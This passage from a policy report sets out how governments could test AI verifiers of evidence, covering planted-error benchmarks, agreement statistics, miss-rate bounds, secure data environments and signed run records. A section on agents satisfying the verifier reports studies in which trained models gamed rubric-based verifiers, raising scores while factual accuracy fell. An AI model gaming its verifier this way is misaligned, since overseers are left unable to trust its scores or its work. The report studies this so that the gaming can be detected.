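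Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, built such a set from 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They made one clean copy and three faulty copies of each paper. A model planted up to four errors in each faulty copy, at most one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general content. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. For example, a subtle numerical error changes the second decimal place of a number between the abstract and the body, while a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. The set has 357 errors in total.

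Given the same one-sentence instruction, GPT-5.5 found 60.5 percent of the errors in the astrophysics papers and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9 percent. Detailed instructions raised Gemini's share to 37.3 percent. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, found 70.6 percent. It retrieves the cited papers and found 46.7 percent of the citation errors, while no other system found more than 26.7 percent. Its lead disappeared on the machine-learning papers, so a ranking from one field may not hold in another.

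Most systems had false alarm rates below 10 percent. But Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags on clean papers were false alarms. If that module has a blind spot, it could affect both Skepthical's flags and the standard for judging them. A ministry comparing several products should not use part of one to judge them all.

Planting errors of the right difficulty takes several attempts. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but the first version of the test was so easy that it didn't separate the AI systems well. Deleting important text made the test harder. In the final version, the best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a deleted statement that the authors had reported every measure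 they took.

The best system, GPT-5.5, cost about four cents per planted error caught. It made 512 comments on the ten papers, and Litvak did not measure how many were right. Checking them all at 12 minutes each would cost about $6,700, or $94 per planted error caught. Some of the other comments probably point to real faults in the original papers.

### Why planted errors can mislead

*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of test errors. Synthetic errors are planted deliberately. Natural errors arise when a model does its normal work. Semi-natural errors are a model's own mistakes under conditions that make mistakes likely, such as when a document it needs is withheld. Planted errors are easy to produce and count, but they may reflect the habits of whoever planted them, so a verifier that catches them will not necessarily catch the errors a model makes itself.

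Planted errors may also test the wrong part of a program. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a checker that caught 67 of 68 planted errors, all fake citation commands or broken cross-references, with no false alarms. Its full check of 27 real papers produced 1,755 findings. Many were false, mostly because the checker searched by title for references without a DOI, a step the planted errors had not tested.

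Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *HalluPeer*. They trained the model Qwen3-32B to detect reviews that misstate what a scientific paper contains. When they planted such errors in reviews from the NeurIPS conference, the detector caught 85 percent of the faulty reviews, and 87 percent of the reviews it flagged were faulty (its precision). Two experts then read 1,161 real reviews from the same conference and found 20 with errors. The detector flagged all 20, but it also flagged 252 that the experts considered sound, so its precision was 7 percent.

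Most of that fall in precision comes from the lower base rate. Judging from the published figures, about half the reviews in the planted test were faulty, compared with 1.7 percent of the real ones. Even if recall and the false alarm rate had stayed the same, precision would have dropped to about 10 percent. The false alarm rate also rose, from roughly 13 to 22 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, without special training, caught 17 of the 20 real cases and raised only three false alarms.

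Training on planted errors can cause problems if the training set contains too many of them. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) found that trained detectors tend to flag errors at the rate found in their training data, whatever the rate in the text they are checking.

Test sets of natural errors have a different weakness, because they include only errors that somebody noticed. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of published papers whose errors led to corrections or retractions. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of the errors in a mathematics and computer science subset of SPOT. That result is weak evidence of how well the model would find errors subtle enough to have escaped everyone.

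Many machine-planted errors also have to be discarded. In *FLAWS* (2025), quality filters kept only 7 percent of the errors that GPT-5 planted in papers outside machine learning, and 32 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Labels depend on what the labellers saw

In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) collected 800 claims that reviewers had made about 84 papers. Two models used the discussion between the reviewers and each paper's authors to label each claim as supported, partially supported, not supported or impossible to determine. A person settled the 40 percent of claims on which the models disagreed. Two trained annotators also labelled 300 of the claims by hand.

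These "automated" labels, which include the person's decisions, matched the annotators' consensus on 271 of the 300 claims, or 90.3 percent. Of the 78 claims the annotators considered unsupported, 69 had the same automated label.

The models and the person also labelled all 800 claims using only the papers. These labels matched the ones based on the other evidence for only 175 claims. Changing the evidence therefore changed far more labels than replacing the automated process with human annotators did.

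(The paper describes the labels in the 271-claim comparison as the ones based on the papers. But the comparison includes 117 "partially supported" labels, and the whole paper-based set has only 93, so they must come from the discussions.)

The hand-labelled claims were among the hardest for verifiers. No verifier got more than 38 percent right, and a program that always answered "partially supported" would have got 36 percent. The labels may be part of the reason. The verifiers saw only the papers, while the hand labels closely follow what authors and reviewers said in discussion, so a verifier that correctly reported what a paper contains could still be marked wrong. A ministry should give labellers and verifiers the same evidence, and record which passage or file justified each label.

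### Agreement when errors are rare

Researchers often report kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Peerify, the observed agreement was 0.903. The four labels were spread fairly evenly, so chance agreement was only 0.28 and kappa was 0.87. The result is very different for the earlier example of 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong:

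| | Wrong claims | Sound claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 171 | 173 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The verifier agrees with the labels on 179 claims, or 0.895, almost the same as in Peerify. But a verifier that flagged 27 claims at random would agree with the labels on about 83 percent, because nearly all claims are sound. Kappa is therefore

(0.895 − 0.829) / (1 − 0.829) = 0.39

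Kappa can be negative when agreement is high. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal documents, two sets of ratings were identical 78.6 percent of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Nearly all the ratings had the same value, so the agreement expected by chance was already high.

Kappa also doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. Another verifier that caught only four of the ten errors but raised just five false alarms would also have a kappa of 0.39, although it missed six errors instead of two. A ministry that looked only at kappa could not tell the two verifiers apart.

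Some alternatives are worse. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its data are unbalanced, and reports measures such as PABAK, which for two possible verdicts is 2 × agreement − 1. PABAK is reasonable for testing whether two human labellers are consistent, but a verifier that approved all 200 claims would score 0.90 on it without catching any false ones. Raw agreement has the same problem. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which compared 21 model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the reference answers 85 percent of the time on one benchmark, but its kappa was 0.51.

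Anyone who tests a verifier should therefore publish all four counts in the table and report recall on errors separately from the false alarm rate.

### How many errors a safety claim needs

Suppose a vendor reports that its verifier caught every error in a test. If the verifier really misses a share *p* of errors, its chance of catching all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

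(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is slightly too high when *n* is small, so this table uses the exact formula.

| Known errors, all caught | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

VeriLoop's test had seven defective folders, so a verifier that caught all of them could still miss a third of such defects elsewhere. Lin and colleagues' detector caught all 20 real errors, but its true miss rate could be 14 percent.

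A verifier's true miss rate also has to be well below the bound for it to be likely to pass. A verifier that misses 0.5 percent of errors has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 300. If it misses one, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and the ministry would need to test it on about 475 errors in total, with no further misses, to bring the bound back to 1 percent.

The errors have to be independent. If one faulty line of code produces 30 wrong numbers, they should count as one error. The bound also covers only errors like those in the test, so a test with 300 bad citations wouldn't show how well the verifier catches faulty code.

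### What repeated runs add

Running a verifier three times on 100 errors produces 300 verdicts, but *n* in the 3/*n* calculation is still 100. The extra runs help measure how much the verdicts vary by chance, but they provide no information about errors missing from the test set, so they can't substitute for a larger one.

Repeats don't necessarily find more errors either. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times on each paper, and the additional runs caught nothing new.

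A verifier can give consistent results and still be wrong. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) had a model judge rank agents' attempts to reproduce scientific figures. On a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), two runs of the judge agreed at 0.66, but the judge agreed with human experts at only 0.19. Averaging more runs would make the judge's ranking more stable, but not necessarily closer to the experts'. However, the experts agreed with one another at only 0.30. The researchers had also picked cases on which two versions of the judge disagreed strongly, so agreement on ordinary cases is probably higher.

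### When agents learn to satisfy the verifier

A verifier's measured error rates apply only to work that nobody has tailored to pass it. Once a contractor knows which verifier the ministry uses, it can keep rewriting a report until the report passes.

Suppose half of a contractor's drafts are faulty, and the verifier passes 20 percent of faulty drafts and 90 percent of sound ones. Of 100 first drafts, 55 pass, including 10 faulty ones. If the contractor keeps replacing each rejected draft until one passes, and the new drafts are no better than the old ones, all 100 reports eventually pass and about 18 are faulty. The pass rate has risen from 55 to 100 percent, but approved reports are no more likely to be sound.

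Training an agent on a verifier's scores can do more damage, because it changes the agent's work. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model to answer medical and science questions. A verifier scored each answer against a checklist, and the training rewarded high scores. Three stronger models from different companies graded the same answers, but their grades were not used in training.

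With a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, among the checklist items that the verifier had newly begun to credit, the share rejected by all three panel members rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, the two scores rose together and the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

The stronger verifier solved only part of the problem. The panel preferred the trained model's medical answers for 86 percent of questions when it used the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answers for 78 percent when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were also longer and less relevant, and their factual correctness was 0.85 points lower on a seven-point scale. About 90 percent of the checklist's weight was for including something, and very little was for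 penalising errors. A ministry's checklist that rewards a long bibliography and a section on limitations could have the same effect.

Mahmoud and colleagues' panel consisted of models, which can make the same mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a task whose true score a program can calculate exactly. A model had to explain which factors led a set of access rules to allow or block a request. When the researchers trained the model against a verifier that ignored one kind of mistake, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

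The study used a small model on a narrow task, and the size of the damage varied between set-ups. But the researchers could predict the kind of damage before training, partly by measuring how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The flawed verifier did so 21 percent of the time. A ministry could run the same test on pairs of reports when it already knows which is better.

Training against a careful judge can also improve real work. Falck and colleagues trained an agent on their judge's scores, then showed experts 41 cases in which the judge scored that agent much higher than two leading coding agents. The experts preferred it to both in 29 cases, but their preferences differed from the judge's scores in the other 12. Because these were the cases where the judge's scores most favoured the trained agent, they do not show an average improvement.

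The ministry should keep at least one verifier secret, never use its scores to train or select agents, and compare its verdicts with those of the verifier that contractors know about. If the pass rate rises on the known verifier but not on the secret one, contractors are probably adapting their work to the known verifier. Contractors should also have to disclose how many drafts they submitted to any verifier.

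### A test set for government documents

The sets described here mostly consist of research papers, reviews of those papers or the code behind them. Each has something that a government test set could use:

| What a government set needs | Closest existing set | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors in whole documents, with clean copies | Zubeldia and colleagues | No natural errors or records of runs |
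| Natural errors in whole documents | SPOT, from *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | Only errors that somebody had already found |
| Planted and natural errors of the same kind | Lin and colleagues | Only 20 natural errors |
| Individual claims with human labels | Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | Labellers and verifiers relied on different evidence |
| Data and code that a verifier can run | The reproduction benchmarks | Academic studies only |

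*OptArgus* (2026), a system that looks for errors in mathematical models written by AI, has a good test structure to copy, with separate groups for clean cases, cases with planted errors, and natural cases.

A useful test set of government reports could start with 160, ten for each combination of four document types (research reviews, statistical releases, evaluations and forecasts) and four languages, such as English, Spanish, Polish and Estonian. The reports should be originals, because translation would remove local difficulties such as national statutes and decimal commas. Agents should have written at least half of them, with complete data, code and logs. Some should include scanned tables.

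The planted errors should cover the seven failures in the labour ministry's example, from invented sources to overstated conclusions. If a verifier caught all 300 planted errors of one type, the upper bound on its miss rate for that type would be 1 percent. The total of 2,100 errors is about 13 per report, spread over three copies of each report so that no copy has too many. Each language would have only 75 errors of each type, so the same bound within one language would be 4 percent.

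For the natural part, two people would independently check each of 6,000 claims chosen at random from the original reports. If 5 percent of the claims are wrong, they would find about 300 errors. Some faults in code and methods take more than 12 minutes to find, so specialists would also spend two days auditing each of 40 reports.

To set a human baseline, thirty analysts who had not seen the labels would each check 100 claims. If a tenth of those claims were wrong, the analysts would together have 300 chances to miss an error. The ministry would need this baseline to tell whether a verifier that misses 20 percent of errors is worse than its own staff.

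| Task | Hours | Cost at $65 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Planting 2,100 errors (one hour each, plus half an hour for a second person to confirm) | 3,150 | $204,750 |
| Checking 6,000 claims twice | 2,400 | $156,000 |
| Auditing 40 reports | 640 | $41,600 |
| Human baseline | 600 | $39,000 |
| Total | 6,790 | $441,350 |

The time for planting an error is a guess, and it accounts for almost half the total. The estimate also leaves out management, computing and secure access to restricted data. For comparison, Deloitte's contract for the Australian review was originally worth about A$440,000.

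The organisers would have to keep most of the set secret. Litvak notes that publishing a benchmark destroys its value as a test. Replacing a quarter of the reports each year would cost about $100,000, and developers could practise on the retired ones. The organisers should run each verifier on both old and new reports. If it does much better on the old ones, it may have overfitted to them.

CAISI, the AI standards centre at NIST, has already worked with the UK AI Security Institute to build and validate programs that search agents' logs for problems, as its note *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes. The same methods could help label numbers taken from the wrong run.

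Omitted evidence would be the hardest type of error to label. Deleting a known study from a report creates an omission with a clear answer, but specialists searching for natural omissions may miss the same studies the report did. The organisers should therefore report the number of natural omissions as a minimum and add to the labels when a verifier finds a relevant study that the specialists missed.

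## Records, data access and institutions that verification depends on

Even an excellent verifier can't check a figure against a table that the statistical office has overwritten, read an article behind a paywall, or run code on payroll records it isn't allowed to see. These obstacles make every check more expensive, and the labour ministry can't remove most of them on its own.

### Records that everyone could share

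Much of the work in checking public evidence is duplicated. If 20 ministries cite the same evaluation and each spends 12 minutes finding out whether it has been corrected, together they spend $260 on an answer that one person could find for $13 and publish.

Official statistics need a version history as well as a format that programs can read. If the ministry's report gives youth employment as 41.2 percent and the statistical office later revises the figure to 40.8, a program that sees only the current table will flag 41.2 as an error, even though it was the official figure when the agent downloaded it. If the table kept each old value with its dates, the program could confirm that the report matched the figure published at the time.

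The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides part of what verification needs. Its annual report, *Gold Standard Science at HHS* (HHS, 2026), describes a central catalogue of its open data, a common standard for describing datasets, and a series in which its disease control agency publishes the code and data behind its forecasting models. The report does not give the costs of these resources. The agency's improvements to its data site make datasets easier to find and understand, but a checker also needs the old versions. Good catalogues also do not ensure good citations. HHS issued the report 13 days after the US court ruling on its grant notices.

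Permanent copies matter because a working link can lead to the wrong page. In June 2025 the US weather and oceans agency discontinued climate.gov and redirected visitors to a page on its main site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising "Gold Standard" Suppression of Science*. The group campaigns against the administration's science policy, but the redirection is easy to confirm. A program that looks only for dead links would not flag a citation to the old site, even though the link no longer leads to the cited text.

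Better public indexes can also increase legal access to full texts. When Mocan and colleagues added two free archives, Europe PMC and CORE, to their search, the share of biomedical references they could download rose from 21 to 35 percent, or about 64 more of the 458. They retrieved 93 percent of references that had an identifier and 45 percent of those without one, so identifiers are worth adding even to free documents. For paywalled articles, governments could negotiate a joint licence that explicitly lets programs read the text, or require free access to research they pay for. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted such a requirement in August 2025 for articles and data from research it funds.

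Corrections and retractions need a shared record too. Correction notices can be uninformative, like the entry "References edited" in ENISA's log. A useful entry would record the document's identifier, the date, the old and new wording, and whether the change affects a conclusion. A program could then alert every ministry that had cited the old version.

### Running a verifier on confidential data

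The ministry can't send its payroll file to an outside verifier, but it can bring the verifier to the file. A secure research environment is a set of computers on which approved people can analyse confidential records without being able to copy them out. In Denmark, the national statistics office lets approved analysts, universities and ministries use detailed records about individuals for research, according to the OECD. A check of the 4 percent figure in such an environment could work like this:

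1. The data custodian, which is the organisation responsible for the records, loads the payroll file and records its hash.
2. The ministry sends in the agent's program, a description of the method and the verifier. Any language model has to run on the environment's own computers, because a query to a model elsewhere could carry records out.
3. The verifier re-runs the program, writes a second one from the description and compares the results. The environment logs every run.
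4. The custodian inspects whatever the verifier wants to take out and removes confidential details.
5. The code, the approved results and a record of the run leave the environment. The payroll file stays.

Inspecting outputs is harder when the verifier is a language model, because it may quote a worker's record as an example in its explanation, or an error message may print one. Tables that are harmless alone can also reveal a person when combined. If one table shows 12 workers at a firm and another shows 11 workers aged 25 or over, subtracting one from the other isolates the single worker under 25. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, a memo to US agencies (Vought, 2019), calls this kind of risk the "mosaic effect". The simplest precaution is to let the verifier export only a fixed table of results and one of a few set verdicts. Approved staff can read its explanations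 inside the system that holds the records.

Vought's memo also recommends tiered access, in which the custodian prepares versions of a dataset at several levels of detail. A verifier could find many coding errors in a less detailed version and use the full file only for the final run.

### What a signed record proves

An outsider still has to trust whoever carried out these steps. The Transparency Certified (TRACE) project aims to give outsiders a record that a program can check. In TRACE's design, the operator of the computer system certifies the original run instead of the researcher, and readers don't necessarily have to repeat it.

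The operator lists every file and its hash at each stage, including the final one, after the custodian has removed anything confidential. It describes each processing step in a standard vocabulary and signs the whole package with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that nobody has changed the package since. TRACE's slides contrast this with a World Bank certificate that says in English that staff followed a similar process, a statement that no program can verify.

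For the 4 percent, an outsider would check the signature, calculate the hashes of the published program and results, and compare them with those in the record. The custodian should publish one hash for the whole payroll file rather than one for each worker. Otherwise someone could guess a worker's details, hash the guess and see whether it matched.

| What the record supports | What it leaves open |
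|---|---|
| The operator signed it and nobody has altered it since | Whether the operator is honest and has kept its key safe |
| The published program is the one that ran | Whether the program counts job changers as new hires |
| A payroll file with this hash went in | Whether the ages and dates in the file are right |
| The published results came out | Whether the report describes them fairly |

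Everything below the first row depends on trusting the operator. *TROV* (Li, McPhillips and colleagues, 2025) reduces that dependence a little with a vocabulary that lets a reader compare each assertion in the record with the system's documented capabilities. For example, an assertion that a program had no internet access should count only if the system is known to block that access.

A signed record of one run also doesn't show that it was the only run. But the operator of a secure environment is well placed to count runs, because the analyst can't use the confidential file anywhere else. If the operator signed a list of all 12 runs, including the ones that crashed, the ministry would not have to rely on the agent or the contractor to report the number. Such a list could fit into TRACE's published steps, and a government buyer should ask for it.

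CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes a French service that repeats analyses of confidential data. The service is a partnership between CASD, which provides secure access to the data, and cascad, a non-profit certification agency. A specialist runs the researcher's code on the data and tests whether it produces the published tables and figures. This is stronger evidence than a signature on the original run, because a second party has confirmed the result, but it requires a person with access for every study. It would make sense to sign every run automatically and repeat the analysis only for results that support major decisions.

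### What to require with each report

The ministry can get most of what a verifier needs by asking for it in the contract:

- Code: every program behind a reported number, with the software versions it needs.
- Data versions: the source, download date and hash of each file, or a signed record if the data are confidential.
- Analyses tried: a list of all runs, including failed and discarded ones.
- Selection rule: how the contractor chose the reported result, written before the first run, with a date and reason for any later change.
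- Audit trail: the instructions given to the agent, its actions and outputs, the checks made, and the name of the person who accepted each result.

*TRACE* (2026), a paper on governing AI-assisted research, presents a working prototype of such a trail called TRACE-OS, a set of tools and plain record files. The paper is unrelated to the certification project of the same name. When an agent revises an analysis, the record links the researcher's instructions to the new code, the resulting table, the checks and the decision to accept it. Work that nobody has accepted stays visibly marked, which would help the ministry see whether a person ever approved the seventh run. The paper states that keeping this record doesn't guarantee better research.

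*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews the papers and released materials for 24 AI research systems, mostly in machine learning, to assess how much of this they already disclose. Its reporting checklist sets a minimum standard of evidence for each item.

| Item | Minimum evidence | Systems that disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | A list of those points | 21 of 24 (88%) |
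| Code | A repository that runs | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| Attempts and selection | The number of attempts and the rule for choosing among them | 16 of 24 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | Enough to re-run the work | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| How novelty was checked | The method and an independently checked sample | 9 of 24 (38%) |

The figures in the last column are probably too high. Ding and colleagues recorded whether code was available but didn't test whether it ran, so some of the 20 may not meet the checklist's standard. The figure for attempts and selection is also uncertain. A second reader, who used only the abstracts of ten papers, agreed with the original classification of that item 60 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for released materials. Still, the gap between code and traces is large, and it matters for the ministry because it could not tell from the code alone that the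 4 percent came from the seventh run.

Ding and colleagues also propose three checklist items that they did not measure: where the comparison method came from and how well the researchers tuned it, whether the reviewer is independent of the system that produced the claim, and whether the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. For a policy evaluation, records of the literature search would be more useful than the novelty item.

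The incomplete logs in *Into the Unknown* showed that asking for records is not enough. When the contractor delivers the package, the ministry should run a program that opens every file, compares the hashes, re-runs what it can and looks for gaps in the run numbers. The contractor would receive its final payment only after the package passed.

### What existing rules already demand

Some of these requirements already apply to US agencies. The US Information Quality Act dates from December 2000, according to ACUS's *Information Quality Act*, and led to government-wide guidelines on the quality of information that agencies publish. Vought's memo updated how agencies must apply them. It sets a higher standard for "influential" information, which includes analysis without which an agency would find it hard to reach the same decision. Agencies must describe the data and methods behind such analysis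 well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce it, and should publish specialised code where law and policy allow. The memo expressly covers machine learning and other current and future forms of AI, as well as outside research that an agency relies on.

People affected by an error can request a correction. The memo says that agencies often took a year or more to reply, and limits them to 120 days unless the requester agrees to more. Agencies must answer each argument about data quality and have different people handle any appeal. However, these rules apply only to information an agency distributes to the public, so they would not cover a faulty unpublished report, even if it persuaded a minister.

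The White House's May 2025 executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, goes further on disclosure. It directs agencies to publish the data, models and source code behind influential scientific information, with exceptions for security and confidentiality, and to hold contractors to the same rules where practicable. It creates no right enforceable in court. Instead, a "senior appointee", who is a political appointee rather than a career official, runs the process for handling alleged violations. That is a poor arrangement for judging evidence that embarrasses the government. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the administration already uses its discretion to dismiss valid research. Whatever the merits of each case, the risk is real, and it would be lower if someone without a stake in the policy applied the rules on evidence quality.

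The House of Representatives has also passed the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, which would make agencies publish the "critical factual material" behind new rules and guidance, as open data where possible. An agency that withheld any of this material would have to explain why and describe its efforts to widen access. The bill authorises no extra money. It passed in February 2026 by 362 votes to 1 and went to a Senate committee, according to the legislative tracker The Lobby.

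In Britain, the current edition of *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) covers both published and unpublished analysis. Its firmest rule is that the analyst and the assurer, who checks the work, must always be separate. Departments remain accountable for analysis they buy in. The book also calls for logs of data, assumptions and decisions, and a statement of the checks done. Departments should publish a list of their business-critical models at least once a year.

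| Subject | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Publish it for influential information, with exceptions | Document it for the assurer; publishing is optional |
| Data | Publish them or offer restricted access | Keep a log and control versions |
| Independent check | Peer review of influential scientific information | A separate assurer for all analysis |
| Contractors | Same rules where practicable | The department stays accountable |
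| Errors | Affected people can request a correction | Leaders should review failures and share the lessons |
| Number of analyses tried | No explicit requirement | Record the methods considered, but not every run |

The last row shows the most important gap for agent-produced analysis. A note on the methods considered was a fair summary of the work when an analyst needed a week for each version, but an agent can try a dozen versions in an afternoon. HHS's 2026 integrity policy comes closer to closing the gap by encouraging registering studies in advance and reporting all results, including null ones.

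The British rules have two other weaknesses. A contractor may fill the roles of analyst, assurer and approver, so the required separation could amount to two employees of one firm. The book also treats AI mainly as a "black box" whose inner workings nobody can easily inspect, which is true of the language model but not of the program it writes. The ministry can read that program line by line and should check it like any other code.

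### Who should run the checks

No institution is strong on every count. The ratings below are judgements, and they would vary by country.

| Institution | Independence | Skill | Access | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department | Low if it has already announced the policy | Knows the policy; technical skill varies | Full | Wants a usable report on time |
| Supplier | None | Knows the analysis best | Its own runs and files | Wants acceptance and payment |
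| Audit office | High | Strong on records; often short of specialists | Strong legal powers, usually after the decision | Gains credit for finding faults |
| Statistics agency | Fairly high | Strong on data, weaker on policy | Already holds many confidential files | May be slow to fault its own data |
| University centre | High, unless the department funds it | Strong on methods | Needs approval for each project | Earns more from new papers than routine checks |
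| Private assessor | Depends on who hires it | Can recruit specialists | Set by contract | Wants repeat business |

The supplier should check its work before delivery, when it can fix errors most cheaply, but that check should not count as independent. A small team inside government can do the main check. Britain's tax authority, HMRC, has a team that reviews analysis from across the department, including a sample of its business-critical models. Smaller departments could share such a team or buy reviews from the Government Actuary's Department, which checks models across the public sector. The statistics agency would host and sign runs on confidential data.

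An audit office is best placed to test the whole arrangement by re-checking a random sample of accepted reports. Some audit offices already have relevant skills. OECD's *Policy evaluation* describes how Norway's audit office used machine learning to analyse more than 300,000 police cases when it examined efforts against cybercrime. But it also lists evaluators' limited AI expertise as a barrier, so most offices would probably need to hire or train people first. Universities could design the tests and investigate disputed methods, which would suit their incentives better than processing a steady flow of reports.

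A private assessor can add capacity quickly, provided that the ministry chooses and pays it.

### Who should pay

The case for public funding is that the benefits are spread across many institutions. Suppose a shared test set costs $441,350, as estimated earlier, and saves each ministry that uses it $30,000. No ministry would build it alone, even though 20 of them would together save $600,000. The same applies to archives, version histories and records of corrections. The Replication Engine proposal, published by the think tank IFP, argues that individual publishers won't build a checking system because the benefits go to the whole research community.

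Whoever buys or sells a report should pay to check it. If checks were free, a ministry would have little reason to ask for short reports with few unnecessary claims, and a supplier could submit careless work and let the public checker find the mistakes. Charging them for checks would give both a reason to prevent errors, and the price of the report would include the cost of checking it.

This reply is convincing for individual reports but not for shared resources. Public money should pay for the records, test sets and secure environments, and the ministry's budget for each study should cover its check. If a report fails its check, the supplier should pay for the next check. Agencies required to publish their evidence also need funds to do so, or they will have to take staff from other work, possibly from checking.

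### A pilot to find out what checking costs

These choices rest on very little cost data. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to help assess 1,304 papers on benchmarks for AI agents against criteria for public-sector use, including whether they reported cost. No benchmark met all the criteria. Researchers who do publish costs usually count computing but leave out the hours staff spend finding files, inspecting confidential outputs, following up false alarms and arguing with suppliers.

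A pilot could measure the hours spent checking reports. A ministry would commission 72 reports over a year or two and randomly choose half to come with the full package of code, data versions, runs and audit trail. The same team would check all of them and record its time on each step. An outside group would then audit 20 of the reports, so that a quick check that missed serious errors wouldn't count as time saved.

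With 72 reports, the pilot would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in average checking time from 40 to 30 hours, if times typically vary by about 15 hours from report to report. At $65 an hour, the main costs would be:

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Checking 36 ordinary reports (40 hours each) | 1,440 | $93,600 |
| Checking 36 reports with the package (30 hours each) | 1,080 | $70,200 |
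| Preparing 36 packages (8 hours each) | 288 | $18,720 |
| Auditing 20 reports (16 hours each) | 320 | $20,800 |
| Total | 3,128 | $203,320 |

The hours are guesses, which the pilot is meant to replace with measurements. If they are right, each package would cost $520 to prepare and save $650 of checking, but two more hours of suppliers' time would erase the net saving. The ministry should therefore also ask every bidder for two prices, with and without the package, before it reveals which option it will buy. It should publish both prices with the checking times, the errors found and the length and type of each report, so that other governments can work out what the same checks would cost them.
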